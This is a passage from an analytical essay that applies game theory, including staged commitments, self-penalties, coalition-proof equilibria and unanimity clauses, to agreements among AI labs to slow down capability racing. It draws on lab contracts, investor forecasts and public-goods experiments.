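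The terms of a contract matter more than its headline value. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can leave the largest of them if the supplier commits a serious breach. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). That contract is worth more than $40 billion on paper but commits Anthropic to only about $3.75 billion at any time. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how firmly those contracts bind OpenAI.

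Anthropic needed the capacity that these contracts provide, and a supplier that builds data centres wants a guaranteed buyer. Nothing suggests that Anthropic signed them to intimidate its rivals, but they have the same effect on its incentives regardless of its motives. By publishing its prospectus, the company has also let its rivals see how costly a slowdown might be for it.

### Investors

Investors could also bind a lab to race, for example by lending it money on the condition that it releases a new model by a certain date. No frontier lab appears to have disclosed such a term. Anthropic's founders largely control the company through a special class of shares, so outside shareholders would find it hard to make it move faster. Amodei says the company has at many points given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission.

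A lab's forecasts to investors are weaker commitments. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of $600 billion for its spending on computing, and in July it raised the target to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). A company that can raise its target by $256 billion in five months can presumably lower it too. That would disappoint its investors and might make it harder to raise money, but the company would not owe anyone a fixed sum for slowing down.

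### Committing in small steps

Large promises cause trouble because one player can transform the game before anyone else can respond. Geffner and colleagues therefore propose that players make their promises in small instalments:

1. Each player promises to give up something in particular outcomes, either by paying another player or by burning it. A player's new promises for any one outcome cannot exceed a small cap.
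2. Everyone sees the promises, which are binding and change the payoffs.
3. Each player votes on whether to hold another round. A single vote against ends the process, and the promises made so far stay in force.
4. When the rounds have ended, the players choose their actions.

The players also need a plan for what to promise in each round, and a fallback equilibrium in case someone departs from the plan. In the game with payoffs of 10 and −3, the cap is 1 and the fallback is for both to choose A. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises to pay player 2 another 1 for (B, B). The payoffs from (B, B) go from 10 and −3 to 9 and −2, then 8 and −1, and finally 4 and 3. The players then stop making promises and both choose B.

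Player 1 would like to stop after two rounds and keep 8, but if it does, player 2 chooses A and both get 0. This threat is credible because A is player 2's best reply to A. Player 1 cannot remove the threat in a single round, because a player who alone switched from A to B would lose 2, and a promise of at most 1 would not cover that loss. Player 2 therefore gets the full 3, whereas a single offer from player 1 might have left it with −1.9.

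The cap also makes the threat in Chicken much weaker. If player 1 can promise to burn at most 1 per round, it needs 12 rounds to bring the total above 11, and player 2 can end the process after the first. Player 1 swerving while player 2 goes straight is then still an equilibrium, and it gives player 1 a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

Geffner and colleagues compare this procedure to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up its weapons gradually so that neither is ever defenceless. They also consider a simpler remedy, a final vote in which any player can cancel all the promises. It works at least as well in theory, but they find it unrealistic because it lets players annul each other's binding contracts. Labs that negotiated a single document could approximate this vote with a unanimity clause, but the clause would not cover a lab's contracts with outside parties, such as a cloud company.

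### What the theorems guarantee

The theorem for payments applies to any finite game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium to serve as the fallback. For any division of the game's largest total payoff that gives every player strictly more than the fallback, there is a positive cap under which the staged procedure has an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs.

Under the theorem for burning alone, if an outcome already in the game's table gives every player strictly more than the fallback, then for every small enough cap there is an equilibrium in which the players are certain to reach that outcome and burn nothing. The outcome with the largest total payoff may not qualify, as in the game with payoffs of 10 and −3.

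If the players do not randomise, an equilibrium is non-degenerate when each of them would strictly lose by switching alone. If they do randomise, any choice they leave unused must be strictly worse than the ones they use, and the equations that determine their probabilities must have only one solution. The fallback then survives small changes to the payoffs. The published theorem for burning mentions only "a Nash equilibrium", but its proof relies on a non-degenerate one. A game from the same paper shows why:

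| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

(A, A) is an equilibrium, and (C, C) is better for both players. But (A, A) is degenerate, because player 1 gets 5 from either A or B when player 2 chooses A. Player 1 can therefore promise to burn a tiny amount if both choose A, and then vote to stop. This makes B dominant for player 1, and player 2's best reply is also B, so player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 2. Even a very small cap doesn't prevent this, so player 1 will never accept the 6 it would get from (C, C).

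### Staged commitments between labs

Universal racing is a non-degenerate equilibrium in the three-lab example, since a lab that paced alone would see its payoff fall from 5 to 1. The labs could therefore use it as their fallback. In each round of talks, every lab would commit to burning 1 more if it raced while both others paced. After four rounds, a lone racer would get 9 instead of 13, and universal pacing would be an equilibrium. If a lab refused to take part in a round, the others would end the talks and all three would race.

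Universal racing has to remain an equilibrium during the four rounds, or the labs could not credibly threaten it. Fligler's contract is designed to remove that equilibrium, with a penalty above 8 for racing in any circumstances. Labs that had completed the four rounds would still need to trust one another, unless they then agreed on larger penalties.

The number of rounds could be a problem. In the general construction, it grows in proportion to the number of players, the largest payoff and the number of choices each player has, and halving the cap doubles it. If each unit in the example stands for $10 billion and the cap is $1 billion, the labs would need 31 rounds to push the penalty above $30 billion. At one round a month, that would take more than two and a half years, far longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents.

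With a larger cap, the labs would need fewer rounds. Universal racing in the example survives any change smaller than 4, so each lab could promise 3.5 in a single round. But this works only because the labs know the payoffs. The proofs assume that every player knows all of them, and Geffner and colleagues leave the case of private information open. They also give no realistic estimate of how large the cap could be, so real labs would have to guess. Too large a cap would bring back the self-serving commitments it is meant to prevent.

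The procedure also assumes that no player can make commitments outside it. Labs routinely sign contracts with suppliers and investors without asking their rivals, and OpenAI's spending target rose in five months by far more than any plausible cap. An agreement would have to require each lab to disclose new long-term compute contracts, and perhaps to limit them. The threat to end the talks for good is less convincing between real companies, because they could restart them later.

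Even if all this worked, the theorems show only that a good equilibrium exists, and there are usually many. With payments, the three labs could divide the total of 30 in any way that left each with more than 5, and each would want the largest share. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default in advance, such as an equal division of the gains. They also think inefficient outcomes are unlikely to be much worse than the original equilibrium, since anyone can stop after the first small promises.

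With burning alone, labs have less to argue about, but they can still disagree about which outcome to sustain. Four outcomes in the example give every lab more than 5. In one, every lab paces. In each of the other three, a single lab races and gets 13 while its rivals pace and get 6. By the theorem, self-penalties could sustain any of the four. A lab could therefore hold out for an agreement that exempted it from the speed limit, and its rivals would still do better by signing than by racing.

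## When several labs break the agreement together

A self-penalty of 3.5 would stop any of the three labs from racing alone, since a lone racer would get 9.5 after the penalty and gets 10 by pacing. But two labs would both gain by secretly agreeing to race while the third paces, because each would get 14 before the penalty and 10.5 after it. Universal pacing is still a Nash equilibrium at this penalty, because the definition considers only players who change their choices one at a time.

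Labs could act together by merging, pooling their computing capacity or sharing models, and some already own part of a rival or sell it chips.

### Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter definition in 1959. A set of choices is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of players, of any size, can gain by changing their choices together while everyone else's choices stay the same.

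If the members of a group cannot pay one another, a joint change is worthwhile only if every member gains. If they can, which economists call transferable utility, the group's total only has to rise, because members who gain can compensate those who lose. Suppose that two labs would get 19 and 9 by racing, instead of 14 each, and 10 each by pacing. The lab that gets 9 would refuse to race without a payment. But racing would raise the pair's total from 20 to 28, and the other lab could pay it 5, leaving both with 14. Fligler assumes transferable utility, reasoning that players may sign other contracts among themselves before the game.

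This definition assumes that the members of a group stick to their plan. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. Two such labs might agree to race, but if each would do better by pacing while the other raced, neither would have reason to keep the agreement. In a coalition-proof equilibrium, no group has a profitable plan that is also stable, where "stable" means that no smaller group within it would want to break the plan.

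With a penalty of 3.5, two labs can plan to race together and neither will want to back out, because if one races, the other gets 10.5 by racing and only 6 by pacing. Universal pacing is therefore neither a strong nor a coalition-proof equilibrium. If the third lab expected the other two to race, it would race too, since it would get 1.5 by racing and 1 by pacing. The only coalition-proof equilibrium is universal racing, which gives each lab 1.5 after the penalty, compared with 5 without a contract. A penalty that is slightly too small could thus leave all three labs worse off than no penalty.

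Which definition suits AI labs depends on how they cooperate. A court would be unlikely to enforce a secret agreement to break a safety contract, so two labs with only a private understanding would be in the position Bernheim and colleagues describe. But a merger binds both labs permanently. Contracts to pool computing capacity or license a model are also enforceable, and they give the partners a way to share their gains. For labs that could do these things, strong Nash equilibrium with transferable utility is the right test. It is also the safer test for whoever drafts the contract, because every strong Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof.

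### The penalty needed to stop two labs

The table shows what each racing lab gets after the penalty. A lab gets 10 if all three pace.

| Penalty | One lab races alone | Two labs race together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 14 |
| 3.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 |

A penalty just above 3 stops one lab from racing alone, and a penalty above 4 also stops two from racing together. If only one of two partners races, they get at most 13 + 6 = 19 between them, less than the 20 they get by pacing. All three labs together cannot improve on their total of 30. Universal pacing is therefore a strong Nash equilibrium at any penalty above 4, even if labs can pay one another.

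When the penalty is between 4 and 8, two labs can still get stuck racing while the third paces, but they can both gain by switching to pacing together. With a penalty of 5, the switch raises each one's payoff from 9 to 10, and neither then wants to go back, since racing alone would give it 8. When the penalty is above 8, pacing is each lab's best choice whatever the others do, so the labs would not need to coordinate.

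A merger could weaken the penalty. Two labs that owe 5 each for racing would lose 10 between them, which is more than their joint gain of 8. If they merged and the contract charged the new company only once, it would lose 5, gain 8 and race. Two separate labs could get the same result if one raced and the other officially paced but used its partner's new model. With a penalty of 5, the contract would therefore have to charge a merged company for both labs it replaced and treat the use of a racing lab's model as racing. A penalty above 8 would deter the pair in both cases even if they paid it only once.

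### Fligler's theorem

Fligler proves that a losing contract can stop groups as well as individuals from defecting in any *n*-player prisoner's dilemma. With the penalties from his formula, universal cooperation is a strong Nash equilibrium, even when players can transfer utility to each other. If some players cannot cooperate fully, the same is true of the most cooperative outcome still available.

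The theorem depends on how Fligler defines an *n*-player prisoner's dilemma. Any two players must face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between themselves, whatever the other players choose. In particular, the two must each do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

When each player has only two choices, this premise already makes joint defection unprofitable. If several players defect together, any two of them would do better if they both went back to cooperating. They would do better still if the remaining defectors followed, because Fligler's definition implies that a player always gains when others cooperate more. Every member of the group therefore gets less than it would under universal cooperation, even before paying a penalty. Only a lone defector can gain, so the penalty needs to deter only lone defectors. The larger penalty in Fligler's formula makes cooperation dominant, but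 it isn't needed to rule out joint defection.

The penalties matter more when labs have several choices. Suppose one lab goes at a reckless speed and its partner goes fast. By the premise, the reckless lab gets less before penalties than it would by going fast alone. It also owes a larger penalty than it would for going fast, and the smaller penalty is already enough to make going fast alone worse than keeping the agreement.

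The premise fails in the three-lab example if the third lab paces, because the other two get 14 each by both racing and only 10 each by both pacing. (If the third lab races, the premise holds, since the other two get 5 each by racing and 6 each by pacing.) A drafter who relied on the premise might choose a penalty of 3.5, which would stop a lab from racing alone but not two labs that agree to race together.

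### Would two racing labs gain more than one?

The payoff of 14 is invented, and real labs might not gain in the same way. Two racing labs can split what they take from the third, but they also compete with each other and create more danger than one racing lab would. Gan's model includes all of these effects, because the labs compete for one prize and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. Gan does not examine pacts between two labs, but the model's payoff formula and published figures are enough to estimate what the two would gain.

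The common rule in the model has each lab spend 0.06 percent of its computing capacity on capability research. Suppose that one lab keeps to this while the others break it:

| Research by the labs that break the rule | One lab breaks it | Two labs break it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 percent | gains about 40 percent | each gains about 13 percent |
| 50 percent (full speed) | gains about 40 percent | each loses about 42 percent |

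The percentages compare a lab's payoff with what it would get if all three kept to the rule. Two labs that race at full speed are worse off because they make a catastrophe much more likely, which agrees with Fligler's premise. But a small joint breach leaves both labs better off, because it raises each one's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 43 percent while adding only about 4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

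In both rows, however, a lab gains more by breaking the rule alone than with a partner, so a penalty large enough to stop one lab would also stop two. In the three-lab example, a partner adds to a racing lab's gain, so stopping two labs takes a larger penalty than stopping one. Whether joint violations require a larger penalty therefore depends mainly on whether a second racing lab increases or reduces the first one's gain.

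These results assume Gan's 75 percent chance of catastrophe under full-speed racing. In the lower case of 25 percent, two labs that race at full speed lose only about 4 percent each. If labs thought the danger was even smaller, or expected a bigger prize, a joint race might become profitable.

### A condition that rules out every group

A simpler result applies to the three-lab example and does not need Fligler's premise about pairs. Suppose each lab's penalty exceeds its gain from racing in every situation, and no pacing lab benefits when another lab races. Then no group of labs can gain by breaking the agreement together, even if its members can pay one another.

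The proof takes any group in which at least one member races:

1. Each racing member would do better to pace, given what the other labs are doing, because its penalty exceeds its gain from racing. With a penalty of 9, one of two racing labs would go from 5 to 6.
2. Now let the other racing labs switch to pacing as well, one at a time. The payoff of the lab that has already switched cannot fall, because no pacing lab benefits when another lab races. In the example it rises from 6 to 10.
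3. Each racing member therefore gets less than it would under universal pacing. By the same reasoning, a member of the group that paces gets no more than it would under universal pacing.
4. The group's total is therefore lower than under universal pacing. Payments within the group cannot change that total, so they cannot make every member better off.

In the three-lab example, a pacing lab's payoff falls from 10 to 6 and then to 1 as its rivals start to race, so any penalty above 8 stops every group from breaking the agreement. The result gives a sufficient penalty, but not always the smallest one. In this example, any penalty above 4 is enough.

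It seems reasonable to assume that no pacing lab benefits when a direct competitor races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, a firm's profits fall as its rival becomes more capable, and the rival's progress never makes a disaster less likely.

Fligler gives a three-player game in which the assumption fails, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma and his theorem does not apply to it.

| Players who defect | Each defector gets | Each defector gets after a penalty of 2 | Each cooperator gets |
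|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8 |
| One | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Two | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Three | 2 | 0 | – |

If one player defects, the two who cooperate get 10 each instead of 8. The most a player can gain by defecting is 1, from 10 to 11 or from 1 to 2, so Fligler's formula gives a penalty of 2. This penalty makes cooperation dominant and universal cooperation the only Nash equilibrium. But two players who defect together get 9 each after the penalty, which is more than the 8 they get by cooperating.

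The second step of the proof fails when several labs defect together. A defector's payoff rises from 9 to 10 when it returns to cooperating, but falls from 10 to 8 when its partner also returns.

A penalty above 3 fixes the contract, because two defectors then get less than 11 − 3 = 8 each. No other group can gain by defecting. A pair with only one defector gets at most 13 instead of 16, and all three players together get at most 23 if anyone defects and 24 if all cooperate.

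The players need the larger penalty only if they can bind one another. With a penalty of 2, each partner in a joint defection would rather cooperate while the other defects, since that gives it 10 instead of 9. Two players who could only talk therefore couldn't trust each other to defect, so universal cooperation is coalition-proof. This is true whenever cooperation is dominant, because any defector then gains by backing out of the plan. Two labs that merged wouldn't need to trust each other, so only the larger penalty would work for them.

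If the simple condition fails, someone has to check each group separately. The total penalties its racing members would owe must exceed the gain to the whole group. Three labs form only four groups of two or more, but six companies, as in the White House Accord, form 57. Each calculation also requires an estimate of how the partners would divide a market that may not exist yet.

### Labs that own or supply their rivals

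A pacing lab might benefit from a rival's racing if it owned part of the rival or sold it computing capacity. Google does both with Anthropic. After Anthropic's share sale, Google will own 13.7 percent of the company and Amazon 14.7 percent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.8 percent. Google and Nvidia have each agreed to buy $10 billion of non-voting shares, part of a $26 billion purchase by chip and cloud suppliers including Microsoft.

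These shareholdings probably don't seriously threaten a self-penalty. Suppose Google and Anthropic are two of the labs in the example, and Anthropic races alone. Google's stake entitles it to 13.7 percent of Anthropic's gain of 3, or about 0.4, but Google's own payoff falls by 4. Even if Google owned all of Anthropic, it would gain only 3 and still lose 4.

A self-penalty turns Google's stake in Anthropic into a reason to oppose racing by Anthropic. With a penalty of 9, Anthropic's payoff falls from 10 to 4 if it races alone, and Google, as a shareholder, bears about 0.8 points of that 6-point loss. Amazon and Nvidia have less to lose than Google from competition with Anthropic's models, but the penalty would reduce the value of their shares too. Owning part of a rival also makes a lab slightly less eager to race, because harming the rival reduces the value of its own investment.

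Supply contracts are more of a problem, because a supplier gets paid for its chips whether or not its customer owes a penalty. According to Parekh (2026, *AI*), Anthropic has roughly $400 billion of computing commitments that involve Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and OpenAI plans to buy them too. To sell more of these chips, Google has also promised to cover up to $44 billion of rent on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*). If a slowdown left the tenants unable to pay, Google could owe some of that rent.

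Suppose Anthropic's racing earned Google an extra profit of 2 on chips. Google would still lose in the example, because it would get 6 + 2 = 8 instead of 10. But if competition from Anthropic cost Google only 1 instead of 4, Google would get 11, a gain of 1. It could then encourage Anthropic to race by offering it cheaper chips, and an auditor would find it hard to tell this discount from ordinary business. To deter the pair, Anthropic's penalty would have to exceed its own gain of 3 plus Google's gain of 1.

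Whether Google would benefit depends on its profit from these chips and on how much a rival's lead would hurt its own AI business. Neither figure appears to be public. Nvidia is a clearer case, since it earns most of its money from chips and would lose little if one of its customers overtook another. The definition of a strong Nash equilibrium covers only groups of players in the game, so a supplier that hasn't signed the agreement could still pay a lab to break it. A prudent penalty would include some margin for such payments.

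### Fines that return to the group

When several labs race together, burning a penalty has a clear advantage over paying it to other labs. Suppose two of the three labs race and each owes a fine of 5.

| What happens to the fines | Each racing lab gets | The pacing lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab burns its fine | 9 | 1 |
| Each lab splits its fine equally between the other two | 11.5 | 6 |
| Racing labs pay only the lab that paced | 9 | 11 |

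If the labs split their fines, each racing lab pays 5 but receives 2.5 from its partner. It ends up with 11.5, more than the 10 it would get by pacing, so the fine does not deter the pair. The same fine would deter a lab from racing alone, because that lab would get only 8. A drafter who checked only that case would miss the problem. To deter two labs from racing together, a split fine must exceed 8, compared with 4 for a self-penalty.

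The same thing happens with more labs. If *m* of *n* labs race and each splits a fine *f* equally among all the others, each racing lab loses a net amount of only

*f* × (*n* − *m*)/(*n* − 1).

When each lab that races pays a fine split equally among the other labs, labs that race together recover part of their fines from each other. With six labs, each racing lab loses four fifths of the fine on net if two race, but only one fifth if five race. Under a self-imposed penalty, each racing lab loses the full amount however many race.

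If the fines went only to labs that paced, two racing labs could not refund each other. But in the example, the pacing lab would then get 11, compared with 10 if everyone paces, so it would prefer that both rivals break the agreement.

A racing lab could also recover money from a partner that paced. Fligler gives an example in which three players get 7, 7 and 11 if all cooperate, and 16, 5 and 3 if only player 1 defects. Player 1 gains 9 by defecting, so a fine of 10 should be enough to stop it. The result depends on where the fine goes:

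- If player 1 pays the whole fine to player 2, the payoffs become 6, 15 and 3. Player 2 can now pay player 1 to defect. Any payment between 1 and 8 leaves both with more than 7.
- If player 1 splits the fine equally, the payoffs become 6, 10 and 8. A payment of 2 from player 2 to player 1 then gives both of them 8.
- If player 1 burns the fine, the payoffs become 6, 5 and 3. The first two players now have only 11 between them instead of 14, so no payment can make both better off.

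If player 1's whole fine goes to player 2, raising the fine can't stop the two from breaking the agreement together, because player 2 can return the money. If the fine is split equally, it has to exceed 14 to stop them. If player 1 burns the money instead, a fine just above 9 is enough to stop player 1 from breaking the agreement, either alone or with player 2.

A lab that owns shares in another lab can recover part of a fine it pays to that lab, even without a secret agreement. If Google paid Anthropic a fine of $10 billion, the payment would raise the value of Google's stake by up to $1.37 billion.

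In other settings, payments can hold up even when several parties deviate together. In *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, Lazrak and Zhang (2025) model a committee voting on a reform whose benefits exceed its costs. Opponents may try to buy the votes of members who only mildly support the reform, and enthusiastic supporters can promise those members money if it passes. Lazrak and Zhang prove there is always a set of promises that no group can profitably upset, provided nobody can reduce a promise without the recipient's consent. Without that rule, even a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

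A rule of this kind would not prevent the manoeuvre in Fligler's example, because player 2 receives the fine and willingly gives some of it back. With a self-penalty there is no recipient who could do so. (The labs might still agree to cancel the penalty altogether.)

### When cooperation is a public good

Fligler also extends losing contracts to public goods games with any number of players. Pacing resembles these games in some ways, since each lab that slows down reduces the danger for everyone.

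In the standard version, each of *n* players has one unit to keep or put into a common fund. The fund multiplies the contributions by *a*, which is between 1 and *n*, and shares the result equally. A player who contributes one unit gets back only *a*/*n* of a unit from it, which is less than 1. Each player therefore prefers to keep its unit, even though all would gain if everyone contributed.

Fligler's premise about pairs requires that when two players each contribute a unit, each gets back more than one unit, so 2*a*/*n* > 1, or *a* > *n*/2. With six players, *a* must be above 3. If it is lower, two players do better by both keeping their units than by both contributing, and Fligler warns that his analysis may not work for small coalitions. He also sees little reason to make two players cooperate if they would both rather not.

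The simpler condition still works in this standard game. A player always gains 1 − *a*/*n* by keeping its unit, and a contributor always loses when another player stops contributing, so a penalty above 1 − *a*/*n* deters any group from breaking the agreement. With six players and *a* = 2, a player who keeps its unit gains two thirds if it acts alone, one third if one other player does the same, and nothing if two others do. The gain is largest for a player acting alone, so a penalty above two thirds is enough.

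Fligler's own version adds a threshold. The fund produces the good only if total contributions reach a minimum, and otherwise everyone gets their contribution back. A safety agreement may well have a similar threshold if slowing down achieves little until enough labs join. The refund is much less realistic, because a lab that slowed down for six months while too few others did cannot get that time back.

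This version also limits the penalties so that none can leave a player with less than it would have got if everyone had defected. Universal cooperation is still a strong Nash equilibrium, but it need not be the only equilibrium. In the three-lab example, labs that all raced would owe nothing, because their payoffs would already be at the limit of 5. No lab would gain by pacing alone, so universal racing would be an equilibrium again. A limit might make labs more willing to sign, but they would again have to trust one another to pace.

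## Labs that refuse to sign

A self-penalty binds only the labs that sign it. Suppose each of the three labs decides whether to sign a contract with a penalty of 9 for racing. Labs bound by the contract will then pace, and the others will race. The payoffs depend on how many signatures the contract needs to take effect. In each cell, the first number is a lab's payoff if it signs and the second is its payoff if it refuses.

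| Rivals that sign | No minimum | At least two signatures | All three signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or 5 | 5 or 5 | 5 or 5 |
| One | 6 or 14 | 6 or 5 | 5 or 5 |
| Two | 10 or 13 | 10 or 13 | 10 or 5 |

If the contract takes effect however few labs sign, signing amounts to choosing to pace, so the labs face the original dilemma again and nobody signs. Fligler therefore suggests a unanimity clause, under which the contract takes effect only if every lab signs. A lab then cannot lose by signing, because the contract never requires it to pace while a rival that refused to sign is racing.

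Under such a clause, signing is only weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. Fligler's abstract calls it "strictly dominant," which by the usual definition would mean that a lab does better by signing no matter what its rivals do. But if even one rival refuses, the contract is void and the lab gets 5 whether or not it signs, as the last column shows.

The discrepancy comes from Fligler's definition of dominance, which compares equilibria instead of individual choices. Roughly, signing counts as dominant for a player who does at least as well in every equilibrium with the contract as in every equilibrium without it, and sometimes better. Dominance in this sense shows that the labs should want the contract in force, but not that each will sign it.

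Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, since a lab gains nothing by signing if both its rivals refuse. This is probably a minor problem. If signing doesn't lower a lab's payoff, any chance that both rivals will sign is reason enough to sign. If legal fees and disclosure lower the payoff by 0.5, the lab needs to put that chance above 10 percent, because signing gains it 5 when both rivals sign. The labs could also sign in public, one after another. A lab that saw two signatures would get 10 by signing and 5 by refusing, and the first two labs could foresee this.

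### Would the others let the deal die?

The unanimity clause works much less well if the labs can write a second contract. Suppose one lab refuses to sign and the deal collapses. The other two get 5 each if they race and 6 each if they make a pact between themselves, so they prefer the pact. The lab that refused then races alone and gets 13, when it would have got only 10 by signing. The clause therefore deters a refusal only if the other two labs would not make a pact without the third.

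If they would not, the middle column of the table applies, and each lab would like to be the one left out. In three equilibria, two labs sign and the third refuses, but nothing determines which lab refuses. If the labs decide independently and all sign with the same probability, that probability is 40 percent in equilibrium. A pact then forms only about 35 percent of the time, and all three labs sign about 6 percent of the time.

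The threat to abandon the deal would be credible if a partial pact were worse for its members than a race. If two labs got 4 each by pacing while the third raced, they would rather race and get 5, so the third lab would have to sign. The clause is therefore weakest where a partial pact would benefit its members most. The labs that worry most about catastrophe are also likely to find the threat hardest to carry out, because they value even a partial slowdown the most.

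Two labs could make the threat more convincing with another self-penalty. Each could promise in advance to burn slightly more than 1 if it joined a pact that left out the third. A partial pact would then be worth less than 5 to each of them, so they would race if the third lab refused. The third lab would therefore get 5 by refusing and 10 by signing. This promise carries the same danger as the driver's in Chicken. If the third lab refused anyway, perhaps because it expected to win the race, all three would race when two of them could have been pacing.

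The two signatories could also pay the third lab to join. Suppose it currently gets 13 and they get 6 each. If each signatory paid it 2 to pace, it would get 14 and they would get 8 each, so all three would gain. But a lab that expected such an offer would have even more reason to refuse at first, because it would end up with 14 instead of 10.

### Bargaining with parties who can stay away

Economists have debated the same problem in response to Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) argue that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and then the participants bargain. In a simple model of a public good, they find equilibria ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Even very small costs of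 making an agreement eliminate the efficient equilibrium, and the remedy they outline is a kind of coercion.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives an example of how a party can gain by refusing to join an agreement. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they share the cost of the better cable, each gains 24 − 16 = 8. But one family can refuse to contribute, wait for the other to buy a cable, and then negotiate for access. The other family does best to buy the cheaper cable and sell access for 10, half of what access is worth to the family that refused. The buyer is left with 20 − 25 + 10 = 5, while the family that refused gets 20 − 10 = 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by sharing the cost.

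If both families refuse, neither gets anything, so they are playing Chicken. A lab that refuses to sign does even better than a family that refuses, because it benefits from its rivals' caution without having to negotiate for access.

The cable example assumes that a family can ignore offers for as long as it likes, which a lab can do by staying away from the talks. It also assumes that a family that stays away cannot make offers of its own, which Ellingsen and Paltseva admit is more debatable. In a later model, in *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016), they find that negotiations between two parties are efficient whether or not the parties are free to decline. With more than two parties who can decline, there are situations in which every equilibrium that meets their consistency condition is inefficient. A deal between only OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore avoid this problem, but a deal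 among the six companies in the White House Accord might not.

In *Efficiency in strategic form games*, Li and Schweinzer (2013) reach a more optimistic conclusion about agreements that need unanimous consent. But they assume that everyone goes back to the original game if anyone rejects the proposal, and two labs with a profitable pact of their own would not do that.

Shutting refusers out of some benefit of the agreement might persuade them to join. In the 2011 model, everyone would join if the members could commit to denying outsiders access permanently, but they cannot, because they would always gain by selling access later. Similarly, signatory labs could share their safety research only with one another, but once a refusing lab was racing, they would have a strong reason to give it the research too, since a catastrophe at that lab would ruin them as well.

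A partial pact can also be stable. Hideo Konishi and a colleague study groups that provide a public good and hold together even though people can free-ride on them. Such groups always exist in their model, but they do not usually achieve the best outcome for everyone. The two-lab pact is an example if it needs both signatures. A member that left would cancel the pact and its own payoff would drop from 6 to 5, and the third lab would lose 3 by joining.

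### Experiments on joining an agreement

People in experiments have been more willing to let a deal fail than the theory predicts. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl tested this in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Participants played in groups of four and could contribute tokens to a common fund. They first chose whether to join an institution that would make its members contribute everything. Those who joined then saw how many others had joined and voted on whether to set up the institution, which required unanimity. People who had not joined could keep their tokens and still receive a share of the fund.

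In one version, each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member of the group. If we ignore the cost of running the institution, the payoffs per token were as follows:

| Members of the institution | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| Three | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Four | 1.6 | – |

These payoffs have the same structure as the labs' decision. Three members do better by going ahead without the fourth person than by giving up, and the fourth does better by staying out. Yet participants often voted against an institution that left somebody out, and most of the institutions that formed included all four people. They seem to have disliked paying for a free-rider enough to give up some of their own earnings. This makes a unanimity clause look more promising, because a potential refuser may believe that the others will walk away. But the participants risked only small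 sums, whereas labs that walked away would also risk an all-out race.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) tested Dixit and Olson's two-stage game. The outcome fell short of full efficiency, as the theory predicts.

Another approach is to have parties join by paying a deposit. Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed this in a 2009 theoretical paper about public goods and international agreements. If everyone pays, each party gets its deposit back when it makes its promised contribution and loses it otherwise. If anyone refuses to pay, the others get their deposits back and the parties play the original game. With a large enough deposit, there is an equilibrium in which everyone pays and then contributes.

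The scheme is a self-penalty held in escrow with a unanimity clause, so it relies on the same threat as any unanimity clause. If one lab refused to pay, the other two could take back their deposits and place them under a new contract between themselves.

Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested refundable deposits with human participants in 2013. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues cite this experiment in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) as evidence that prior commitments promote cooperation. However, McEvoy points out in *Not It* that most coalitions formed to provide a public good can go ahead without some of the beneficiaries, which gives each beneficiary a reason to opt out.

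### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

Han and colleagues apply the idea of prior commitments to a race between two AI developers. Each develops its technology either safely or unsafely for an average of 100 rounds, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. Safe development costs 1 per round, while unsafe development costs nothing and, in their main examples, is 1.5 times as fast. If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

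The probability of this disaster determines whether an agreement is useful. At a speed of 1.5, there are three cases:

- Below about 33 percent, unsafe development is better for the developers collectively, and it is also what they choose.
- Between about 33 and 78 percent, they would do better collectively by developing safely, but unsafe development tends to spread.
- Above about 78 percent, safe development spreads without an agreement.

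Before a race, the two developers can commit to safety. The commitment holds only if both agree. If one of them then breaks it, its rival or an outside institution slows that developer down. A developer that openly refuses to commit faces no punishment, but developers willing to commit will not develop safely when racing against it.

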